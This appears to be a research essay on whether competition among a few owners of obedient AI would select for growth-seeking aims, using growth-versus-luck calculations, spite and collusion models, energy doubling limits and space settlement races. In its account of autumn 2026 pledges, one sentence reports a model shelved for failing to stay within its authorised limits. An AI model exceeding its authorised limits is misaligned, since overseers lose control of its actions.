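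Generosity has cost the very rich very little each year. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return, so giving lowers their growth from 5% to 4.7% a year. At the 38% relative volatility of large American fortunes, it would take more than 17,000 years for the advantage of giving nothing to outweigh luck.

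Giving up gains slows a principal more when capacity grows faster. If a principal's capacity doubles every year and it gives up 6% of the gain, its logarithmic growth falls by 3 percentage points instead of 0.3, and selection would overtake luck after about 155 years at the same volatility. If it gave up half of its gains, it would lose 29 percentage points, and selection would overtake luck within two years. Moderate generosity would therefore be almost neutral even in a boom, but a principal that used much of its gains for present aims would quickly fall behind.

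A principal may also grow more slowly because its aim rules out profitable methods, for example if it wants humans to approve every important decision or refuses to build weapons. If the aim is an outcome, a patient principal can postpone it, gathering resources now and restoring human control later. But some aims are about conduct. A principal that values honesty can't deceive everyone for thirty years and fully achieve its aim by being honest afterward. It would have to change its aim to converge on the strategy of a rival that is willing to deceive.

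*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's essay, lists other ways aims affect the ability to gain influence. AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals whose success is easy to check, and people coordinate more easily around simple goals. Assuming that AI systems are intent-aligned removes part of this problem. Even so, an owner who wants more computing power can measure progress every day, while one who wants people to flourish may not recognise a serious mistake for years.

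Wei Dai adds that humans may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. If an AI respects its owner's mistaken instructions, the owner will do worse than an ideal planner would. Christiano replies that an owner could give the AI a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence and leave the owner in control of that influence, and the AI could then work out the details. This reply seems stronger for owners who delegate freely than for owners who want to make decisions themselves.

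### Fanatics, cautious owners and gamblers

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticises Christiano's argument. He points out that people can care about the distant future and still have terrible values, and that religious or political fanatics may gain influence faster than people with values like Christiano's. He illustrates this with the replicator equation, a standard model in which a group's share rises if it spreads faster than the average. People with long-term aims like Christiano's start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The share of people with aims like Christiano's rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics take over.

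Crawford doesn't claim that these rates are realistic, and he considers it implausible that either group would always spread faster. His example shows that selection for patience doesn't determine which aims win among patient groups. Some of the advantages he attributes to fanatics would matter less to owners of obedient AI. A simple, emotional ideology helps a movement recruit people, but an AI workforce doesn't need to believe in its owner's cause. Being willing to seize power ruthlessly could still help, depending partly on how many rivals there are.

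Crawford also questions whether concern for the future makes people pursue influence as hard as they can. Those who take the distant future seriously may worry more about causing an irreversible disaster and be less sure that their present values are right, and both are reasons to hesitate over drastic action. A principal with short-term aims could act boldly and still shape institutions for generations. This objection weakens the strategy-stealing argument more than the example of the fanatics does, because a cautious principal could copy its bold rival but has a good reason not to.

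Attitudes to risk can lead even patient and confident owners to choose different strategies. Principal A's risky business has a volatility of 70%. An owner who thinks that twice as much capacity is always twice as good would put everything into it, for logarithmic growth of 5.5% a year, while one who follows the Kelly rule would invest 61% and grow by 9.2%. If both invest in the same business, the same luck affects them, so their relative volatility is only 27%. The Kelly investor's advantage then outweighs luck after about 54 years. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible might well invest everything, in which case selection would work against that aim even though its holder is patient and unselfish.

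Forethought accepts that patient investors might come to control more of the world's resources, but notes that their goals could be selfish or misguided. Also, if whoever owns the resources in the first decades makes the major decisions, and those decisions last, patient investors would grow rich too late to affect them.

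## Does having few competitors change what competition rewards?

A principal can gain on its rivals by slowing them down, as well as by growing faster or avoiding removal. If it gives up 1 percentage point of its own yearly growth to reduce its only rival's by 3, its growth advantage δ rises by 2 points. Biologists call this spite, though the term implies no malice. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, follow William Hamilton in defining it as a willingness to harm oneself to harm another more. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a letter in *Nature*, mentions a suggestion that animals may defend larger territories than would otherwise be best for them because this keeps others away from scarce resources. An AI owner that bought more electricity than it could use would likewise keep it from its rivals.

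### Losing money and gaining ground

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both produce 30, the price is 40 and each earns a profit of 30 × 30, or 900. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. If one firm raises its output to 45, the price falls to 25. That firm then earns 45 × 15, or 675, and its rival earns 30 × 15, or 450. Raising output lowers the firm's own profit by 225 but lowers its rival's by 450, so the firm now earns 225 more than its rival.

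If its rival produces 30, a firm that produces *q* earns (60 − *q*)(*q* − 30) more than the rival, and this lead is largest when *q* is 45. If the rival does the same, both produce 45, the price falls to 10, and neither earns anything. Either firm would then fall behind if it cut its output. By going back to 30, for example, it would earn 450 instead of nothing, but the other would earn 675.

The effect on shares of capacity depends on how large profits are relative to capital. Suppose each firm has capital of 10,000 and reinvests everything it earns. The firm that produces 45 grows by 6.75% and its rival by 4.5%, a logarithmic advantage of about 2.1% a year. If these rates lasted and the relative volatility were 30%, luck would outweigh the advantage for about two centuries. With capital of only 2,000, the advantage would be 8.8% a year, and luck would outweigh it for 12 years.

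The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist newcomers who behave differently. His version assumes an infinite population, in which one newcomer hardly affects anyone else's results. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept to finite populations, where a newcomer also changes what the others earn. A strategy is then stable if any lone deviator earns less than the rest, even if deviating raises its own payoff. In the example, an output of 45 is stable but 30 isn't. Schaffer found that players of a stable strategy act partly to reduce their competitors' payoffs, and do so more in smaller populations.

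A year later, *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) turned this into an objection to Milton Friedman's claim that competition retains the firms that maximise profit. The claim can fail when firms are large enough to affect prices. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it lowers its competitors' chances more, it is more likely to survive than they are.

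### Why spite pays less as competitors multiply

An attack on one rival also helps every bystander. Suppose five owners have 100 units of capacity each, and one uses up 1 unit to destroy 3 of another's. The attacker ends up with 99, the victim with 97 and the three bystanders with 100 each. The attacker's share falls from 20% to 19.96%, while each bystander's share rises to 20.16%. With only two owners, the same attack would raise the attacker's share from 50% to 50.5%.

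More generally, suppose an owner with share *s* pays *c* to destroy *h*, both measured as fractions of total capacity. Its share becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c* − *h*), which is larger than *s* only if

*h*/*c* > (1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Attacker's share of capacity | Harm needed per unit of the attacker's own cost |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 28% (OpenAI among the five developers, end of 2025) | more than 2.5 |
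| 20% | more than 4 |
| 10% (SpaceXAI among the five) | more than 9 |
| 0.1% | more than 999 |

Attacking a single rival would almost never be worthwhile for one of a thousand equal owners, but it sometimes would be for one of five, and the largest of the five would find the most opportunities.

A lower price hurts every competitor at once, but the room for spite still shrinks as the number of firms grows. With *n* firms in the example above, each produces 90/(*n* + 1) if it maximises profit, while the stable output is 90/*n*. The two outputs are 30 and 45 for two firms, 15 and 18 for five, and 0.89 and 0.90 for a hundred. The gap narrows because, with many firms, ordinary profit-seeking already drives the price down almost to cost.

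### Copying the winner

Firms can end up in the same place without trying to harm anyone. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) studies firms that copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. In the long run, they all produce the competitive output, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. All the firms face the same price, so whenever it exceeds cost, the firm that produces most earns most, and the others copy it. In the duopoly, the rival sees that an output of 45 earned 675 while its own 30 earned 450, so it switches to 45 and both firms then earn nothing.

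*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other kinds of competition, including contests for a prize and use of a shared resource. AI owners that lobby for the same government contract or draw on the same power grid are in similar positions.

However, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues showed in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) that the theory no longer holds if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs. That firm may still earn the most after a small move away from the competitive output, and the others then copy the move. In principle, the firms could drift to any common level of output. AI owners' costs certainly differ, so the theory would seem irrelevant to them.

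Apesteguia and colleagues had groups of three people choose outputs for 60 rounds. The players saw one another's choices and earnings but didn't know how the game calculated earnings. An output of 20 each would have maximised their joint earnings, 30 was the Nash equilibrium and 40 was the competitive output. They chose 34.1 on average and earned about 40% less than at the equilibrium. Giving one player in each group a fixed bonus should have disrupted the imitation that pushes output up, but the average was still 34.7. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that players may simply have tried to earn more than the others.

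The outcome can change if the players have longer to learn. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), groups of two and three played 1,200 four-second rounds. During the first 50 rounds they competed as fiercely as in earlier experiments. Output then fell well below the Nash equilibrium. Pairs ended close to the output that maximised their joint profit, and groups of three moved a large part of the way towards it. The players seem to have stopped copying the most profitable rival and started matching one another's average output, which punished anyone who expanded and rewarded anyone who cut back.

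This probably wouldn't work for four or five owners. In the experiments reported in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, two firms sometimes colluded, three usually produced the equilibrium output, and four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, a meta-analysis by Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), confirms that collusion without an explicit agreement declines from two firms to three and from three to four. When groups of four played for 1,200 rounds, no group settled into lasting collusion.

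The number of competitors may matter less than it seems to. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* kept the incentives to collude the same for groups of different sizes and found no direct effect of group size on output or profit. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that letting firms talk to each other raised their profits regardless of how many firms there were. AI owners can talk to each other, and they can also reinvest their profits. None of these experiments allowed reinvestment, so a player who fell behind in one round started the next on equal terms.

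### Could a few owners agree to hold back?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects the few people who control AI, warned by truthful advisers, to reach an agreement. They would be playing a repeated game, in which a player who cheats can expect retaliation later, so mutual restraint can be stable.

In the duopoly, if the two firms limit their combined output to 45, they earn 1,012.5 each. A firm that cheats earns 1,139 until its rival notices, and then both return to 900. If the rival notices after one year, restraint is more profitable for firms patient enough to have a discount factor of at least (1,139 − 1,012.5)/(1,139 − 900), or 0.53. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years, the discount factor raised to the power *k* must be at least 0.53.

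| Number of firms | Discount factor needed if rivals notice cheating after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Five patient owners could therefore sustain an agreement even if each could cheat for three years unnoticed. But the calculation assumes that retaliation still works once the cheating is discovered. If three years of secret expansion put one owner too far ahead, the others could no longer punish it. The calculation also assumes that owners care about their own profits. If two owners care only about which of them is ahead, every gain for one is a loss for the other, so they have nothing to agree on.

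Agreements are also vulnerable to holdouts. Suppose four of five firms act as one and the fifth stays out. The market then works like the duopoly, so the four together earn 900 and the outsider earns 900. Each member earns 225, the same as without an agreement, while the outsider's profit quadruples.

Davidson himself lists several obstacles. Ideology or past wrongs may make leaders refuse deals that would benefit everyone. One country's AI may need to inspect the code and training data of another's to check it, but the other country won't allow this until it has checked the inspecting AI. A commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that there is often no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation. In the duopoly, restraint raises the firms' combined profit from 1,800 to 2,025, and any split of the extra 225 leaves neither firm worse off. Owners who expect to compete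 again may still fight over the split, because it affects who is stronger later. Another commenter asks why leaders would listen to truthful advisers, given how often today's leaders choose bad ones.

Davidson still thinks so few people could easily agree. If they didn't, he says, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems competed, and later take control of whatever those systems had won. That might save the owners, but competition would still determine how much each of them controlled.

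### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future.

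A world government could ban unwanted practices that give a competitive advantage. It might form by agreement, or through conquest by a country whose economy suddenly outgrew the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 15% with the industrial revolution, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth remains habitable. A world government would also leave only one principal, which would end the competition without ensuring that the winner's aims are good.

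Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. States face harder problems, because they hide information and can't guarantee that they will keep their agreements. If two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, the weaker could hand over 60% of the disputed resources, but the stronger could then use those resources to demand more.

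Assadi considers deposits that a state would lose if it broke a treaty, and robots that rivals build together to enforce one. As a reason for caution, he describes a 2015 programming contest for software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program could count an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

If defence had a strong advantage over attack, owners could safely ignore their rivals and wouldn't need to coordinate. Some islanders, for example, remained hunter-gatherers while farmers had no ships that could reach them. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. Even if it does, it would protect only what an owner already has, and the owner's share would still shrink if rivals kept expanding into unclaimed resources.

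If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these conditions fail, its probability is at least the product of the chances that each one fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If each chance is 50%, the product is 12.5%. To bring the product below 1% with equal chances, each condition would need at least a 78% chance of holding. Assadi argues only that someone who dismisses the danger must be very confident about at least one of the conditions, and he doesn't defend particular numbers.

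When there are only a few principals, uncontrolled competition is weaker grounds for expecting evolution to shape the future. Assadi expects selection to act more strongly if technological change slows. Until then, luck might largely determine which principal prevails, and the future would then result from neither human choice nor competitive selection.

### Coalitions against the leader

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about competition. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has displaced the rest. When one becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares it to coalition politics, in which everyone bands together against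 whoever is taking over. He notes that even the most powerful agent may be weaker than all the others combined.

Coalitions are effective because they make the condition for profitable spite easier to meet. Suppose a leader holds 40% of capacity and four others hold 15% each. To gain share by acting alone, one of the four would have to destroy more than 5.7 units of the leader's capacity for every unit it gives up. Together the four hold 60%, so they gain share if they destroy more than 0.67 units for every unit they give up. But each would prefer that the other three give up the capacity, and the leader could offer one of them a better deal than the coalition does.

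A coalition that attacks whoever leads would also weaken selection for growth, because growing faster would lead to an attack instead of control. It would preserve several owners, but not necessarily the restrained ones. One commenter on Millidge's talk argues that those who cooperate only because it is useful will betray their allies once it stops being useful. Another notes that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, while humans have treated weaker species badly.

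Millidge accepts that cooperation depends on memory, reputation, communication and roughly equal power. He also concedes that a single agent in control of everything would be a fixed point. Competition could return to a balance after many disturbances, but once one agent had won completely, no rivals would be left to form a coalition.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei.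 But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 29 September the companies behind all five American developers, along with Nvidia, signed an accord with President Trump. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for AI incidents.

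These events show that a few leaders can respond to one another within days when a commitment barely slows their growth. They are weaker evidence that any of them would hold back while a rival caught up. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, but Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised limits rather than to a bargain with competitors. In the last nine days of September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

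## How many rounds of selection fit in before growth ends?

Unless the principals agree to hold back, whoever has the better growth strategy tends to gain on the others for as long as capacity keeps growing. The crossover times so far have been in years, but a faster grower can pull ahead much more in a year when capacity doubles than in a year when it rises by 3%. It helps to measure time instead with a growth clock, which counts doublings of total capacity, and a turnover clock, which counts replacements of principals by death, succession or defeat.

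Capacity can double much more often than its owners change. If it doubles every year, a founder who is 45 at the start will be 58 after 13 doublings, and may well still be in charge. Rapid growth therefore allows many rounds of selection for owners who expand quickly, but very few in which one kind of owner replaces another.

### Doublings left on Earth and around the Sun

Energy sets a rough limit on the growth clock, because computers, factories and the machines that build them all need it. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the figure that Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, use to work out how a civilisation could settle other galaxies. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of this, or roughly 172,000 terawatts. The number of doublings between two levels of power is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

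- from human energy use to all sunlight reaching the Earth: log₂(172,000/20) ≈ 13
- from human energy use to the Sun's whole output: log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶/(2 × 10¹³)) ≈ 44

On Earth, practical limits would come earlier. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, lists the materials needed for a very large solar power system. Covering all land with panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, only eight doublings above present use. Current reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after two or three doublings, although seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs might not need caesium.

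AI capacity can grow more than energy use can, because AI still uses so little energy. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would draw about 20 gigawatts if each needed 1.25 kilowatts, including cooling. That is a thousandth of human energy use, so AI capacity could double ten times before it used as much energy as humanity does now. Chips that did 1,000 times as much work per unit of energy would add another ten doublings. With both additions, the totals would be 33 and 64 doublings instead of 13 and 44.

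### What a 5% advantage adds up to

Suppose one principal's logarithmic growth is 5% faster than its rival's. When the rival has doubled 13 times, the faster principal has doubled 13.65 times, a relative gain of 2^0.65, or 1.6 times. After 44 doublings by the rival, the relative gain is 2^2.2, or 4.6 times. In general, if the rival's capacity grows by a factor *F* and the proportional advantage is *g*, the ratio of the faster principal's capacity to the rival's rises by a factor of *F*^*g*, however long the growth takes.

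Suppose that luck adds 0.3 to the standard deviation of the logarithm of their ratio in a single doubling. After 13 doublings, the faster principal has gained an average of 0.45 on the logarithmic scale, while the standard deviation from luck is 0.3 × √13, or 1.1. After 44 doublings, the average gain is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 2.0. The standard deviation would remain larger than the average gain until about 75 doublings, which is more than the total of 64 available with more efficient chips and all of the Sun's energy.

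Different values can reverse this result:

| Growth advantage | Luck per doubling | Crossover, in doublings | Faster principal ahead after 13 | Faster principal ahead after 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 300 | 58% | 65% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 75 | 66% | 78% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 8 | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 19 | 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 5 | 95% | 99.9% |

With an advantage of 10%, selection would outweigh luck before owners used all of the Sun's energy, but not before they reached the Earth's limit. With an advantage of 20%, or with luck of only 0.1 per doubling, selection would outweigh luck before they reached the Earth's limit too.

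The growth of the five American developers in 2025 gives some idea of how much luck to expect. Their total capacity doubled about twice, and the typical difference in logarithmic growth between two of them was 0.33. If luck caused all of that difference, its effect would be 0.23 per doubling, and the crossover for a 5% advantage would come after 44 doublings. Errors in Epoch AI's estimates could account for the whole difference, so the effect of luck may be smaller.

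### How fast the growth clock could run

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates how quickly physical output could grow once AI and robots do all the work. Today a country that builds more factories soon runs out of people to staff them. If factories could also build robots to do the work, output could go into more factories and robots without reaching that limit. Binder takes 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

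The estimated doubling time is roughly a year, or well under two years once construction delays are included. This estimate assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace human workers. The early doublings would take longer, because few robots or automated factories exist yet. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the later doubling time closer to two years.

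Binder also calculates that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. If one principal reinvested everything and another reinvested half, the first would double 13 times in 13 years and the second 7.8 times. The first would grow about 37-fold relative to the second, and luck of 0.3 a year would almost never reverse that. But these rates would apply only if each principal had a self-sufficient economy of its own. Binder expects competition to push countries and companies to reinvest most of their output, which would shrink the difference between principals.

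In space, the machines that Armstrong and Sandberg imagine would grow slightly faster. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the energy to take the planet apart, turning it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. This takes 31 years, and most of the planet's mass is removed in the last four. By the end, the swarm's area is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times that of the first panels, which is 55 doublings, or one every seven months.

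More advanced technology might allow much faster growth. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system to last one year instead of the usual 25, so it needs far less material. He finds that such a system could double in ten days to a month, even after allowing for transport delays and the factories that make it. He leaves open whether robots, chips and other complex machines could keep up. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

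Current robot production is far below these rates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time at about three years and says that output can't rise much above its trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, powerful movement, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That limit is 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects it to rise.

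Most economists expect AI to have a far smaller effect, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, adding a few percentage points of growth at best, comparable to earlier technologies with many uses. A well-known estimate by economist Daron Acemoglu puts the gain at around 1% of American output over a decade. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI stays as capable as it was in 2023. If output grew by 2% a year, 13 doublings would take about 455 years, and an extra 1% per decade would shorten this by only about 20 years.

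Growth might also start quickly and then stall. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder reckons that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a little over four doublings, over which a 5% advantage would raise the ratio between two principals by only 16%. Binder expects AI to take over the remaining tasks before the shortage of workers becomes serious. He also thinks regulation would delay growth rather than prevent it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

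### Delays cost more when growth is fast

So far luck has been a fixed amount per doubling, but some luck builds up over time regardless of growth. Suppose lawsuits, elections and quarrels among managers produce a relative volatility of 30% a year, however fast capacity grows. If a doubling takes a month, luck per doubling is only 0.3/√12, or 0.09, and a 5% advantage outweighs it after about six doublings. If a doubling takes 25 years, luck per doubling is 1.5, and the same advantage needs nearly 1,900 doublings. Faster growth would help selection in this case.

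It would have the opposite effect if bad luck mainly causes delays. Binder points out that a two-year head start means four times the output when output doubles every year. A follower whose growth is 5% faster would need 40 doublings to catch up, more than the Earth can provide even if AI takes over energy that people now use for other things and chips become 1,000 times as efficient. With a doubling time of 25 years, the same head start would mean only about 6% more output, which the follower would make up in less than two doublings.

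If capacity doubles yearly, a court order that stops an owner's construction for six months would leave it with 71% of the capacity it would otherwise have had, but if capacity doubles monthly, it would have less than 2%. AI could also shorten many such delays, but if courts, governments and power companies kept working at their present speed while factories sped up, a short interruption could decide the contest.

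Turnover depends on the calendar as well. The ten richest American families of 1982 left the top ten at a rate of 1.6% a year. If five AI owners had the same yearly risk of being replaced, and newcomers always took the empty places, growth to the Earth's limit would bring the following number of replacements:

| Doubling time | Time for 13 doublings | Average number of replacements among five principals |
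|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 325 years | 26 |
| 1 year | 13 years | 1 |
| 1 month | 13 months | 0.1 |

In Moran's model, a 10% advantage takes about seven generations to double the ratio of carriers to others. In a population of five, that is 35 replacements, which would take more than four centuries at this rate of turnover. If output doubled every year, a strategy whose only benefit was to make replacement less likely would have almost no time to spread before growth on Earth ended.

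### When technology stops changing

Selection might become stronger once growth slows. When technology changes quickly, the practices that suit it change too, so a useful practice has little time to spread and displace the alternatives, a process biologists call a selective sweep. Assadi thinks this helps explain why the modern world seems to contain so many harmful practices. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make them more competitive.

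In the log-ratio model, changing technology weakens selection. Suppose one of two strategies has an advantage of 20% a year for five years, until a new technology arrives. Each strategy is then equally likely to have the advantage for the next five years. Each period moves the logarithm of the ratio up or down by 1.0. Over many periods, these movements act like luck with a yearly volatility of 20% × √5, or about 45%. Anyone who understood the current technology could predict the next few years but not the next century. If each technology lasted 25 years, a single period would multiply the ratio by nearly 150, enough for one strategy to displace the other almost completely.

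If technology stopped changing, even a tiny advantage could become decisive. With an advantage of 0.01% a year and a relative volatility of 10%, the crossover from drift to selection would come after a million years, a small part of the Sun's remaining life. Turnover would also have time to matter, since even a 0.1% yearly risk of replacement for each of five principals would produce about 5,000 replacements over that period.

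But this works only if owners can still lose capacity to one another. If they could all defend what they had and none died, neither strategy nor luck would change their shares. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age and that life extension might keep leaders in office indefinitely, so turnover could stop along with growth.

He also suggests that once wealth stops growing, population growth might bring incomes back to subsistence level, leaving people little to spend on anything except survival, as in most of history before the industrial revolution. This pressure would be weak among five owners who don't multiply. It could become stronger if they let their AI systems own property and copy themselves freely, since the number of principals would then grow.

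### Would settling space restart the competition?

New territory in space would give owners something to compete for again. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that selection would eventually determine how settlers behave at the frontier. In his model, settlers arrive at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it.

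If settlers at the front could keep pace with each other and still grow in number, some could multiply more slowly in order to travel faster. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until nobody could go any faster without dying out. At that point, an average of only one seed launched from each star would survive to settle another. Settlers at the front who used resources for anything other than expansion would fall behind.

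Hanson assumes that settlers have varied or changeable aims, that colonies are free to act on them, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star and that the process lasts a very long time. A few owners of obedient AI might not meet these conditions, because they could give every probe the same instructions and use error correction to keep copies accurate. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) also makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

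Armstrong and Sandberg describe a form of settlement with far fewer generations. A probe that can survive a trip to a nearby galaxy can also reach a distant one, since the main difference is how long it coasts. Probes could therefore leave for every reachable galaxy at almost the same time, then build more probes to settle the stars around them. Every reachable star would be only two or three stages away. Launching fusion-powered probes carrying 30-gram machines at 80% of the speed of light would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about six hours. With 500-tonne machines, it would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

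Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out this difference in the number of generations. If settlers crossed space in a million short hops, an advantage of one part in 100,000 per hop would compound to a factor of about 22,000, whereas the same advantage per journey would be negligible over three long journeys.

The number of doublings overstates how much selection could happen here. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at around 10²². Going from the output of one star to the output of all of them would add about 73 doublings, bringing the total well beyond the 75 that a 5% advantage needs to outweigh luck. But nearly all of these doublings would follow from two or three rounds of launches, so a better strategy would have only two or three chances to outperform the others.

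Starting shares could matter a great deal in such a race. Sandberg finds that if two groups set out from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival and uses its extra energy to make them faster. A 51% share of capacity at launch could therefore become 100% of the new territory. The weaker group's main hope is to surprise the stronger one, for instance by secretly sending a few very fast probes to the best targets.

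A weaker group could also gather resources nearby before heading for distant targets. In Sandberg's example, the stronger group has 80% of a solar system's resources and takes 240 years to reach a destination 200 light-years away. The weaker group would need 361 years if it went directly, but 214 if it first collected energy from nearby stars for the right length of time. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming those stars first. Once both groups reached the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, extra energy would no longer help, and which group arrived first would depend on luck.

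As on Earth, a patient principal with generous aims could expand the way its rivals do, if its aims allowed that, and act on those aims once there was nothing left to claim. Carrying the instructions for later would hardly slow its probes. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a demonstration that stored data in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, a gigabyte of instructions would make up less than one part in two trillion of the mass of a 30-gram machine.

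The race might also be the last one. Sandberg assumes nobody would try to conquer a settled star, because its owners could destroy the resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. He warns that nobody could enforce an agreement over such distances, so owners who wanted rules against waste or conflict would have to establish them before losing contact.

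## If selection is weak, do principals' aims wander or stay fixed?

An owner who plans to expand now and be generous later must still want to be generous when the time comes. Its share of capacity and its aims can change independently. Suppose again that three of five equal principals want to spread human life and two want monuments to themselves. If one of the two decides to spread human life instead, the share of capacity behind that aim rises from 60% to 80%, although no principal's capacity has changed. The natural logarithm of the ratio of capacity behind the two aims rises by 0.98, as much as a growth advantage of 2% a year would add in 49 years.

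Changes of aims can also cancel the effect of selection. Suppose there are many owners, and those with one aim grow faster than the rest by δ a year. Each year a fraction *u* of them abandon that aim for the other one, and nobody switches back. If *R* is the ratio of capacity behind the first aim to capacity behind the second, *R* rises by (δ − *u*)*R* a year through growth net of defections. It also falls by *uR*², because the defectors add to the other side. The two effects balance when *R* is (δ − *u*)/*u*, which gives the first aim a share of

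1 − *u*/δ.

With an advantage of 2% a year, the faster-growing aim ends up with 75% of capacity if 0.5% of its holders abandon it each year, and with 50% if 1% do. If 2% or more abandon it, it disappears. The formula leaves out luck, so it describes a large group of owners better than a group of five.

### Hanson's worry about large cultures

Robin Hanson thinks human culture is now changing faster than selection can correct it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he distinguishes three kinds of cultural change. Some changes follow a programme that evolved long ago, such as behaving differently in crowded places, and others occur because selection favours one culture over another. He calls the rest drift.

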